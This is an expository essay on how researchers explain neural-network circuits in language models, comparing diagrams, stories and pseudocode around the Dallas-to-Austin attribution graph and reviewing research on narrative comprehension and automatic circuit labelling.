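Leaving things out can also make people trust a causal model less, as in a 2022 study cited by Kleinberg and colleagues where the model omitted information that people expected to see. Highlighting part of a graph avoids this because the rest stays visible, but someone still has to judge what to highlight. Suppose a researcher wants to show what switching off *Texas* would do, and highlights its arrows to *say Austin* and to the output. A reader who follows only those arrows could easily conclude that *say Austin* would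 lose most of its support. Also highlighting the arrows from *Dallas* and *say a capital* to *say Austin* would show what could keep it active.

Software could let readers choose the question. Clicking on *Texas* could highlight everything downstream of it, along with any other inputs to those nodes. This would save little effort in the Dallas diagram because it would highlight most of the graph. It could save much more in a graph with hundreds of nodes, if the clicked node has only a few routes to the output.

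## Causal explanation in the form of a story

A writer who picks one route through a causal graph and describes it step by step is close to telling a story. "Dallas made the model think of Texas, and Texas made it think of Austin" is easy to follow and repeat. People seem to understand and remember stories better than other kinds of text. But a story may leave out parts of the mechanism or add parts that it doesn't have.

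### Narrative and expository text

*Narrative* text recounts particular events in order, usually involving agents with goals, as in "Maya pushed down the handle and air rushed into her tyre." *Expository* text makes general statements about how something is arranged or works. "Pushing down the handle raises the pressure in the cylinder, which opens the outlet valve" is expository because it holds for every stroke of every such pump.

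A text can contain order and cause without being a story. *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text* (Wolfe and Mienko, 2007) uses Brewer's 1980 classification, in which narrative describes events that happen over time and form a causal or thematic chain, while exposition describes the structure and processes of a system.

An attribution graph resembles a narrative in that it records what happened on one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. A story therefore suits an explanation of one prompt fairly well, but it can only illustrate a general claim about how the model answers all questions of a certain kind.

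### How people remember stories

In the 1980s the psychologists Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek proposed that a reader remembers a story as a network of causes. To draw the network, a researcher splits the story into events and asks of each pair whether the second would still have happened without the first. If it would not, and nothing else in the story comes between them, the researcher draws an arrow. Take this story:

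> Maya's tyre was flat. She borrowed a pump from her neighbour, whose door was green. The pump's handle snapped. She took the bus to work and missed a meeting.

Its network looks like this:

```
flat tyre --> borrows pump --> handle snaps --> takes bus --> misses meeting
    |                                               ^
    +-----------------------------------------------+

green door
```

Taking the bus has three causal links, because it depended on both the flat tyre and the broken pump and led to the missed meeting. The green door has none. The theory predicts that people will remember the bus best and forget the door first. In real stories, Trabasso and his colleagues found that people remembered events with many causal links better than otherwise similar events with few, and also judged them more important. But for eight simple stories, causal links, shared references and the time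 a statement spent in short-term memory together accounted for only 31% of the variation in recall.

The arrow from the flat tyre to the bus skips two events. If readers remembered a story as a chain, with each event linked only to its neighbours in the text, their memory would not contain that link. In *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts*, Lorch ran three experiments to test whether readers remember a chain or a network, which can also link events that are not neighbours. Adults read brief stories and then judged, as fast as they could, whether particular events had occurred in them. Readers should recognise an event faster just after a related one, so the speed of these judgements indicates which events they have connected. Lorch presents the results as evidence for a network.

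So readers of a story can remember two routes to the same event. Maya's story has the same structure as part of the Dallas circuit, in which *Dallas* reaches *say Austin* both through *Texas* and directly. If readers remember only one chain from a story about a circuit, it is more likely that the writer left out the other route than that readers forgot it.

### Are stories easier to understand?

*Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) pooled 150 effects from 37 articles, with 33,078 participants. The average advantage for narrative was 0.55 standard deviations, which would put the average story reader ahead of about 71% of essay readers. The table breaks this figure down, and positive numbers favour narrative.

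| Comparisons included | Number of effects | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150 | 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| Tests of memory | 57 | 0.72 | 0.43 to 1.01 |
| Tests of comprehension | 93 | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
| Adults | 77 | 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.77 |
| Aged 16 or under | 73 | 0.67 | 0.33 to 1.01 |
| Spoken test | 21 | 0.92 | 0.59 to 1.26 |
| Written test | 129 | 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.76 |
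| Researchers tried to match content | 42 | 0.57 | −0.13 to 1.27 |
| Researchers did not match content | 108 | 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.79 |

None of the differences between paired rows was statistically significant. The delay before the test, the difficulty of the text and whether people read or listened also made little difference. Yet the studies' results varied greatly, and almost none of that variation looks like sampling error, so something the researchers did not measure must matter a good deal.

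The second-to-last row matters most for anyone choosing how to explain a mechanism, because it covers studies that tried to give both groups the same information. Its average is as large as the others, but its interval includes zero. In the other studies, readers of a story about friendship may have done better than readers of an essay on a technical subject because friendship is a more familiar topic.

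The number of participants is also less impressive than it looks, since about three-quarters of them come from a single article about a school reading test. There are signs of publication bias too. Less precise studies of memory tended to report larger advantages for narrative, although Mar and colleagues found no such pattern for comprehension. The two unpublished studies they included, both involving Hinze, contributed six comparisons, all of which favoured the expository text.

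*Inferential comprehension differences between narrative and expository texts*, a separate meta-analysis by Clinton, Taylor and colleagues, also found an advantage for narrative. It looked only at the inferences people draw from a text, and the average advantage was 0.36 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.66). Readers seem to judge their own understanding less accurately after exposition than after narrative, according to research summarised in *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval on metacomprehension*.

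Mar and colleagues give several reasons to expect such an advantage. Stories resemble everyday experience and stir emotions, which help memory, and children hear stories years before they read an essay. Readers also know a lot about people, so they can guess that someone whose friends leave them out of a party will be hurt. Most of these reasons depend on the story being about people. A writer who wants the same benefits for a pump or a neural network has to bring in a character, and Mar and colleagues warn against forcing all information into stories.

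### A trip through the bloodstream

Wolfe and Mienko explained the circulation of the blood in a story and in two expository texts. In the story, "Alex's Adventure", a man shrinks himself with a machine he built and ends up inside a woman's body. He travels through her heart and blood vessels looking for a way out, and escapes by clinging to a molecule of carbon dioxide as she breathes out. The expository texts gave the same facts without Alex. One traced the blood around the body in order, and the other had separate paragraphs on the heart, the vessels and the blood. All three texts had between 362 and 378 words.

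Ninety students each studied either a story or one of two expository texts for five minutes. They answered the same 17 questions about the circulation before and after, and wrote down what they remembered. Overall, the type of text made no reliable difference to recall or learning. Mar and colleagues list average recall as 34% for the story and 31% and 30% for the expository texts, and average learning as 17% for the story and 20% and 18% for the others. With about 30 students per text, the recall figures are compatible with an advantage for the story as large as the one in the meta-analysis, but average learning was slightly lower with the story.

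The students' prior knowledge mattered more. Those who already knew a fair amount about the circulation learned more from an expository text than from the story. Students who knew more also recalled more of the expository texts, but prior knowledge had no relation to recall of the story. Wolfe and Mienko conclude that people relate the two types of text to their prior knowledge in different ways. Perhaps readers can follow Alex's story from the plot alone but fit each fact in a textbook passage into what they know about hearts. If so, a story might suit a newcomer to neural networks better than it suits an engineer.

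Earlier studies that gave both groups the same content also provide little evidence that stories teach better than exposition. Wolfe and Mienko describe three. In two, people remembered more from exposition, and in one of those they also applied what they learned better. In the third, the format made no difference. A fourth study used textbook-style passages of more than 40 pages, and students learned equally from both versions.

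### One path at a time, with a purpose

On every beat, the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs while the left side pumps blood to the rest of the body. Alex can be in only one place at a time and passes through one side and then the other, so a reader could conclude that the two sides take turns. The expository text that follows the blood in order could mislead in the same way. A general statement such as "both sides contract together" avoids the problem, but it doesn't fit naturally into an adventure story.

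Alex is also trying to find a way out, and nothing in the circulation corresponds to that goal. The goal gives each event a purpose, which may be why a story like this is easy to follow, but a careless reader might conclude that carbon dioxide travels to the lungs in order to leave the body. It leaves the blood there because its concentration is higher in the blood than in the air of the lungs. Wolfe and Mienko did not test for mistakes of this kind.

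Everybody knows which parts of the Alex story are fiction, but this is harder to tell in descriptions of language models, partly because researchers themselves use the language of goals. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, and changing those features changed the word at the end. The researchers call this planning and describe the model as working backwards from "goal states".

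The experiment supports part of that description. A representation of the last word exists early and influences what comes later, and a reader who thinks of it as a plan will correctly predict that replacing it changes the ending. However, the experiment does not show that the model wants a rhyme, or that it compared "rabbit" with "habit" and chose between them as a poet might. The researchers found such representations in only about half of the poems they examined, possibly because their tools missed some, so "the model plans its rhymes" is a good story about the carrot poem but doubtful as a general statement.

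### When a good story seems more likely than it is

Jurors often learn about events in a somewhat haphazard order and have to turn them into a causal story themselves (OnFiction, *juries and stories*, 2011). In 1988 Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie tested whether doing some of this work for them would change their verdicts. People listened to a summary of a murder trial, made up of 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence, and decided whether the accused was guilty.

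All participants heard the same 100 statements, with the prosecution's first. Each side's statements came either in *story order*, which followed the events, or in *witness order*, which followed the testimony at the original trial.

| Prosecution's evidence | Defence's evidence | Chose "guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
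| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

Changing the order of the statements shifted the share of guilty verdicts by 47 percentage points. Since the evidence was the same, at least one group of jurors must have been far too sure or not sure enough. We can't tell which from this result, because story order may also have helped people see real connections that witness order hid. In a later experiment, Pennington and Hastie again varied how easily people could construct a story. This affected verdicts even though people remembered the evidence equally well, so the advantage of an easier story does not seem to come from forgetting the other side's evidence.

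Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing while making it less likely to be true. Suppose researchers are 80% sure of each of three links: *Dallas* activates *Texas*, *Texas* activates *say Austin*, and *say Austin* produces the answer. If the three doubts are independent, the probability that the whole chain is right is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.51$$

which is little better than a coin toss. A reader who sees each step lead neatly to the next could easily feel surer of the whole chain than of any single link.

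### The Dallas circuit in four sentences

Here is the Dallas circuit as a story:

> The model read the word "Dallas" and worked out that the city was in Texas. Next, it noticed that the sentence asked for a capital. It put the two together and recalled that the capital of Texas is Austin. Then it wrote "Austin".

Most people would find this clear, and it gets the main idea right, but it leaves out or alters much of what the diagram shows.

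| In the circuit | In the story | What a reader might wrongly expect |
|---|---|---|
| *Dallas* also acts directly on *say Austin* | Missing | Without *Texas*, "Dallas" would give no support to "Austin" |
| The *capital* and *Texas* branches run in parallel | "Next" puts one after the other | Without *Texas*, the model would not get as far as *say a capital* |
| *Texas* and *say a capital* also act directly on the output | Missing | Everything depends on *say Austin* |
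| *State* gives some help to *Texas* | Missing | The word "state" has no effect |
| Some connections are stronger than others | Missing | Every step matters equally |

Lindsey and colleagues set out to learn whether the model reasons in two steps or takes a shortcut, and they conclude that it does both. The group from five organisations found the same in Gemma-2-2B, where *Texas* features became active on the way to "Austin" but other paths ran straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". The story includes the two-step route, which resembles a person's reasoning, but omits the direct one.

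The loss does no harm on some tests. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the *Texas* features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected from the story. Similar swaps produced "Atlanta", "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople", the last after the researchers activated features for the Byzantine Empire. But some swaps to places that aren't US states needed stronger activation, which a reader of the story would have no reason to expect. The swaps also don't show how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer, because strong enough activation could overwhelm it.

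Researchers can measure the paths. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced a similar question through Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using its individual neurons instead of learned features. They express the strength of each edge as the share of the final output that passes along it. As a hypothetical example, if a source supplies three-quarters of a target's activity and the target accounts for 10% of the output, the edge carries 7.5% of the output. A writer with such figures could say whether most of the support for "Austin" came through *Texas*.

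Their circuit also shows how much the characters in the story depend on the people who name them. The automatic tracing picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into the same six groups as in Claude. The *Dallas* group has two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and one that responds to various places in Texas. Arora and colleagues found that changing the activity of any group except *state* changed the model's top answer, so the groups do affect what the model does. But "recalled that the capital of Texas is Austin" is a generous description of *say Austin*, because the description of one of its three neurons is about words ending in "un".

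Some of the story's faults are easy to repair. "Meanwhile" could replace "next", and "activated" could replace "worked out" and "noticed". The shortcut needs a fifth sentence, perhaps "The word 'Dallas' also made 'Austin' more likely directly, without involving Texas". A writer who cares about the story will be tempted to cut that sentence, because it gives a second explanation for an ending that the reader already understands. With these repairs and a few numbers for the strengths, the story is close to an ordinary expository paragraph.

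## How researchers present neural circuits to readers

Researchers who publish circuits usually combine diagrams with prose. Lindsey and colleagues presented the Dallas circuit as a drawing of six labelled boxes with several paragraphs of commentary, and linked it to a far more detailed interactive graph. Anthropic also explained the work to general readers in a blog post, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Boxes, arrows and colours may mean different things in different papers, even when the drawings look alike.

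### What boxes, arrows and colours have meant

Barez and colleagues credit Chris Olah and colleagues with starting the "Circuits" research programme in 2020, which studied networks that classify images. One of its best-known drawings explains a neuron that responds to cars. Each node is a neuron, shown as an artificial image that strongly activates it and looks something like a window, a wheel or a car body. Each edge is a small grid of the network's actual weights, arranged by position in the image, with red squares for weights that excite the car neuron and blue squares for weights that inhibit it. The grid for windows is red at the top and the grid for wheels is red at the bottom, so a reader can see that the neuron responds to windows above wheels. The prose mainly needs to name the neurons, but the reader has to trust that each image is typical of what activates its neuron.

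In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The nodes in their diagram are groups of *attention heads*, the components that move information from one word to another. A node's position shows which word it works on, and the arrows show which words each group reads from and writes to. The diagram shows that a group called "name movers" copies something to the end of the sentence, but readers have to rely on the group's name and the experiments in the text to know that it copies names.

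Ameisen and colleagues use features instead because a large component such as an attention head does many unrelated jobs. They label nodes with words and edges with numbers. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues use attention heads and other components as nodes, identified by their place in the model. Each edge is a *signal*, a narrow piece of information that caused a head to attend to a particular word, and a language model writes a short description of it. They traced the Dallas prompt this way in Gemma-2-2B. Readers have to trust the descriptions, which passed a statistical check for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

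| Published form | Node | Edge | Position on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | a neuron, shown as an image | a grid of weights | place in the image (within each grid) |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | a group of attention heads | what the heads read and write | a word in the sentence |
| Ameisen and colleagues, interactive graph, 2025 | a feature at one token | its contribution on this prompt | token across, layer upwards |
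| Ameisen and colleagues, simplified figure, 2025 | a supernode | a group's contribution, without its size | mostly chosen for convenience |
| Franco and colleagues, 2026 | a component of the model | a signal, described in words | depends on the drawing |

Colour is even less consistent. In the diagram Franco and colleagues use to explain their method, a red arrow carries a signal to the word that is attending and a blue arrow carries one to the word it attends to. A reader used to Olah's drawings could mistake the blue arrow for inhibition. Ameisen and colleagues use green for positive connections and purple for negative ones in their charts, and shades of brown to distinguish the paths in a drawing about addition.

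### From a raw graph to a published figure

Roughly a hundred features are active on each token of a prompt, and the graph of their connections can have millions of edges even when the prompt is short. Ameisen and colleagues first prune the graph by estimating how much each node influences the output. They take the absolute size of every edge and rescale the edges so that those arriving at each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If the matrix $A$ holds the rescaled edges, the matrix of influences is

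$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

where the first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on. To take invented numbers, suppose the output gets 40% of its input from *Texas* and 60% from *say Austin*, and *say Austin* gets half of its own input from *Texas*. The influence of *Texas* on the output is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The researchers then choose a threshold for how much of the total influence the remaining nodes must keep. They report the effect of four thresholds on a graph for one prompt about an acronym. The *completeness score* is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that the graph accounts for, with anything pruned counted as unexplained.

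| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Keeping four times as many nodes as the default raises the score from 0.70 to 0.87, so a reader who wants most of the remaining explanation has to read a much larger graph.

The next step is to label the features. A researcher opens the pruned graph in a viewer and clicks on a node to see passages of text that activate the feature and words that it promotes. Features in the early layers often respond to particular words, and features in the late layers often promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are harder to label. Even on addition, where the researchers could check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found they had mislabelled some features by relying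 on passages of text. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it was active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

The researcher then merges features into supernodes by hand. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar edges, depending on which claim the figure has to support. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Some members of a group fit its label only for the prompt being studied. For example, their *Michael Jordan* group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They do not measure how coherent the groups are, and leave readers to judge whether the groupings make sense.

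Finally, the researcher draws the supernodes and arrows that seem to matter, leaving out features whose role is necessary but obvious, such as those that detect that a prompt is about maths. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these drawings for completeness, so the 0.70 in the table applies to a pruned graph, not to the figure most readers see. Anthropic estimates in its blog post that understanding the circuit for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort.

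The commentary explains the labels, walks through the main paths and warns about simplification. It can also mention what the drawing omits. In the Dallas graph, for example, Lindsey and colleagues noticed a feature that makes "Austin" *less* likely just when the model is about to produce it. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. The figure's six supernodes don't include this feature, so someone who saw only the figure would think that everything in the circuit pushes towards "Austin".

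### Testing the Dallas figure

The table compares what the figure predicts with what happened when Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the Dallas circuit. They found the California features for the last test by tracing the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

| Intervention | Prediction from the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress *Dallas* | *Texas* and *say Austin* weaken, *say a capital* does not | As predicted, and the model named other state capitals |
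| Suppress *capital* | *say a capital* and *say Austin* weaken, *Texas* does not | As predicted |
| Suppress *say a capital* | The answer need not be a capital | The model gave answers that were not capitals |
| Replace *Texas* with California features | The answer changes to California's capital | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The researchers fixed the labels and groups before they measured these effects, so they could not redraw the boxes to fit the results.

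The tests are better evidence for the two branches than for individual arrows. Suppressing *Dallas* cuts off both its route through *Texas* and its direct route to *say Austin*, so the result can't show how much each route contributes. Separating them would require suppressing *Dallas* while holding *Texas* at its normal level.

Some agreement between the graph and the experiments is also automatic. The researchers apply each change up to a chosen layer and block knock-on effects before that point. Lindsey and colleagues explain that this guarantees that effects on features in those earlier layers match the direct effects in the graph, and they give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which the method does not guarantee. Ameisen and colleagues usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect, so the effect sizes in figures may not be typical.

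In the methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature in each of many pairs and measured the effect on the other. They ranked the pairs by this effect and by the influence the graph assigned, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A short arrow in a figure is therefore probably more reliable than a long chain of arrows.

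### What the figure leaves out, and what prose can add

Ameisen and colleagues publish examples where their own method fails, and these show which gaps a writer can fill with sentences.

The graph takes the model's attention as given, so it can miss the most interesting step. For example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the answer, but not that the model attended to it because it came after "Aunt". Researchers already knew about this mechanism from simpler models, so one sentence can explain the missing step.

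A graph of a model answering a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended shows that the model answered "B" because a feature was active on the text of option B, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions suggested that these features influence the answer. Their explanation of the rest is partly conjecture. They can say so in prose, but an ordinary arrow in a diagram looks the same whether it represents a finding or a guess.

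Attribution graphs also include only active features, although an inactive one may be important. Lindsey and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and found features for being unable to answer. These features are active by default when somebody asks Claude a question, but features for familiar names, such as Jordan's, switch them off. The model answers a question about Jordan partly because the features for being unable to answer are inactive, and a default graph has no node for them. A writer can supply this missing part of the explanation in a sentence.

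A writer can report the gaps left by error nodes but can't fill them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal.

Prose can also make a finding sound too general. Each graph describes one prompt, but a writer can easily make a general claim such as "the model uses a feature for saying 'during'". Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Boxes with the same label in two figures may therefore contain different features.

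The replacement model introduces some distortion before anyone draws or describes a circuit. It lets one feature act on many later layers, which shortens the paths a reader has to follow. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for a replacement whose features each act on a single layer. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer version produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the multi-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The single-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, but the shorter graph did not. If the original model has this reinforcement too, the shorter graph misrepresents how it works.

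A figure also cannot show the roughly three-quarters of prompts where the method gave no satisfying explanation. Readers learn only from the text that Lindsey and colleagues call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample".

### A circuit written as a program

A writer can also present a circuit as a short program. Wang and colleagues summarised theirs as three steps, which look like this in *pseudocode*, an informal notation for programs:

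```
names = all names in the sentence       # Mary, John, John
remove every name that appears twice    # leaves Mary
output the remaining name
```

Unlike an attribution graph, the program covers every sentence of this type, so it makes a prediction for any new one, such as a sentence with different names. But it doesn't show which parts of the model carry out each step, and different mechanisms could fit the same three lines. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's circuits for this task depend on the order of the names, while those of Pythia-160M, another small model, depend on details of the wording. Attention heads received different signals in these cases, so a model seems to have several ways of finding the right name.

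The usual account of the Dallas circuit takes two lines:

```
state = state_containing("Dallas")      # Texas
output capital_of(state)                # Austin
```

This has the same fault as the four-sentence story, since it leaves out the shortcut. It also has exact steps where the circuit has contributions that add up. A program closer to the circuit would give each possible next word a score:

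```
for each possible next word:
    score = support from "say a capital"
          + support from "Texas"
          + support from "say Austin"   # fed by both, and by "Dallas"
output the word with the highest score
```

This version includes every arrow that reaches the output, but is hardly easier to read than the diagram.

Addition shows how far a program can go. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59, and found one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. As a program, the main idea is:

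```
last_digit = lookup(ends in 6, ends in 9)   # ends in 5
rough_size = lookup(about 30, about 59)     # about 92
output the number near rough_size that ends in last_digit   # 95
```

This is clearer than the graph, but it doesn't predict the results of the interventions well. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. They describe the model as using several heuristics together instead of a coherent step-by-step program.

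Researchers may also disagree on which program to write. In a later review, Lindsey and colleagues describe evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of the same task show lookup tables. They suggest that the replacement model used to build the graphs can "shatter" geometric structure in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues see less conflict, and describe their features as essentially showing more and less precise versions of the trigonometric method.

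Other circuits contain steps that don't help with the task. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. They found a feature that promotes even numbers when the starting year is odd. A tidy program would omit this feature, though it is part of what the model does.

### Viewers and toolkits

An interactive viewer lets readers check some of the labels they would have to accept in a printed figure. In May 2025, Anthropic released its tracing method to the public, with a viewer hosted by Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The *circuit-tracer* software library computes graphs, displays them for annotation and lets users set features to chosen values to see how the output changes, according to its PyPI page. People had made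 more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the five-organisation review.

The viewer suits readers who already know the notation. Lindsey and colleagues describe the original version as fairly complex and slow to master, and they present all their key results in simplified figures so that nobody has to use it. Newcomers therefore still depend on what the researchers chose to show, although an expert can open the graph and dispute those choices.

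Franco and colleagues' method produces smaller graphs to begin with. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, their circuits in Gemma-2-2B average 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges for the earlier method they improved on. For a task about choosing "he" or "she", the average is 8 nodes and 7 edges, which would fit in a figure without grouping by hand.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, another toolkit, which stores circuits as data. It can find and test a circuit with four lines of code. It records the model, the task, the method used and a score for each component, and other software can use this record to edit or shrink the model. A person could turn the record into a drawing, but a list of scores has the drawbacks of a sentential representation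 and doesn't explain what any component does.

To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. They can disable a component by setting its output to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt. Seth and colleagues cite evidence that this choice can change which method of finding circuits looks best, so CircuitKIT reports six checks instead of one. A reader who sees a single score beside a published circuit needs to know how the researchers calculated it.

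### Where authors disagree about form

Lindsey and colleagues found the raw data of attribution graphs "not particularly useful on its own" and count the interactive viewer among their most important contributions. They argue that interpretability is ultimately a human project, so its methods are useful only if people can understand and trust the results. They also believe that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully, and that their written account of a mechanism almost always leaves something out. On this view, written accounts and simplified drawings help readers begin to understand the graph but can't replace it.

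Ameisen and colleagues also call their published accounts "simplified stories", but they attribute much of the difficulty to current tools. They hope that better features, pruning and visualisation will make short explanations less misleading. Franco and colleagues likewise want cleaner graphs, which they get by tracing attention directly, without a replacement model. Seth and colleagues focus more on a standard format that makes circuits easy to compare and reuse.

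The five-organisation review compares interpretability to biology, where researchers use models at many levels, from molecules to ecosystems, for different purposes. It asks which practical uses require hypotheses as precise as those in the addition study. Someone checking whether a model relies on the name of a state might need only the six-box Dallas figure, while an engineer who wants to change the answer without side effects would also need the shortcut and the strength of each connection.

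## Turning circuit graphs into words automatically

Three recent systems automate much of the sorting and naming of features in an attribution graph. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) clusters neurons by what activates them and which words they promote. Patel and colleagues have a language model read short descriptions of features and sort them into groups. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses fixed rules to sort features by how they respond to a few test prompts. Each system turns a graph with hundreds of parts into a list of named groups, and each team tried its system on the Dallas question.

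### How the systems make and name groups

Patel and colleagues start from a pruned attribution graph of Gemma-2-2B and use GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, for every step:

1. For each feature, the model reads five passages that activate it and the words it most promotes and suppresses, and writes a description of 10 to 35 words.
2. The model reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, together with the prompt and Gemma's three likeliest next words, and proposes named groups.
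3. It assigns the remaining features to those groups in batches of 50, or leaves them out.
4. In a last pass, it merges groups that mean the same thing, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

The instructions limit names to five words and rule out groups about grammar. They also separate features that represent Texas from features that push the output towards "Texas". The model isn't given the graph's arrows, or where in the network or the prompt each feature is active. Annotating a graph costs about 5 US cents for 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for about 585 features.

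ADAG starts from a set of related questions, such as one about the capital of each state. For every neuron that matters on a question, it computes an *attribution profile*, which consists of two lists of numbers. The input list gives how much of the neuron's activity came from each word of the question, and the output list gives how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely answer. Two neurons belong together if both lists are similar. On one question, ADAG scores a pair as

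$$s = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

where $a$ is the similarity of their input lists, $c$ is the similarity of their output lists, and a negative similarity counts as zero. Suppose "Dallas" activates two neurons in much the same way, so that $a$ is 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Then $c$ is negative and the score is 0. If $c$ were 0.1, the score would be 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. ADAG averages these scores over the questions, and a clustering algorithm splits the neurons into a number of groups that the researchers choose, which was 64 for the state capitals.

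A language model then writes several candidate descriptions of each group's input list and output list. Another model, or another copy of the same one, predicts the measurements from each description alone. ADAG keeps the input description and the output description whose predictions correlate best with the real measurements, and a further model condenses the two into a label of one to three words. Labels for groups that mainly suppress words take the form "not[southern capitals]". The profiles come from gradients, a fast way of estimating how much one part affects another. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Matryoshka Attribution* that such estimates can miss parts that matter causally, and ADAG cannot describe a part that its estimates have missed.

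Birardi and Paulo use a language model only to write test prompts, which they call probes. For the Dallas prompt, the probes include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". A program records which words activate each feature most strongly, then uses fixed thresholds to name the feature. For example, a feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes is named after that word. If a feature in the later layers peaks on words such as "is" and "the", the program searches up to seven words away for a content word and names the feature "Say" followed by that word.

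One feature in the Dallas graph shows why the probes help. In the original prompt it peaks on "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. In the probes it also peaks on "the" and "as", just before the word "capital", and the program names it *Say (capital)*. The program then groups features that have the same role and name. Anyone who disagrees with a name can find the threshold that produced it and change that threshold. The rules depend on a list of 87 English function words, and they gave incoherent results on a French prompt until the researchers added French function words.

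### Scores from a language model

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human-made groups for 15 graphs. They had a language model describe each group, then gave a language model two tests. In *feature detection*, it had to pick which of ten features belonged to the described group. In *text detection*, it had to pick which five of ten passages activate features in the group. The last row below covers 20 graphs of addition problems, which had no human-made groups.

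| Groups made by | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random sorting | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |
| Pipeline, addition problems | 87% | 70% |

The pipeline's groups are clearly better than random ones, but the feature detection test overstates its lead over people. The pipeline sorts features by their descriptions, and in this test a language model matches descriptions with descriptions. People also consider what a feature does in the graph, which the test doesn't measure. On text detection, which uses the original passages, the pipeline and the people score almost the same.

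The wrong options also affect the score. They come from ungrouped features, and people had grouped only about 34 features per graph. If a careful annotator groups five Texas features and leaves others out, several of the wrong options may also be about Texas. The pipeline sorts every feature, so the ones it leaves ungrouped are probably mostly irrelevant, which could explain part of the jump from 80.8% to 93.4%. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge gave much the same ranking on feature detection, so the result does not depend on using one particular judge.

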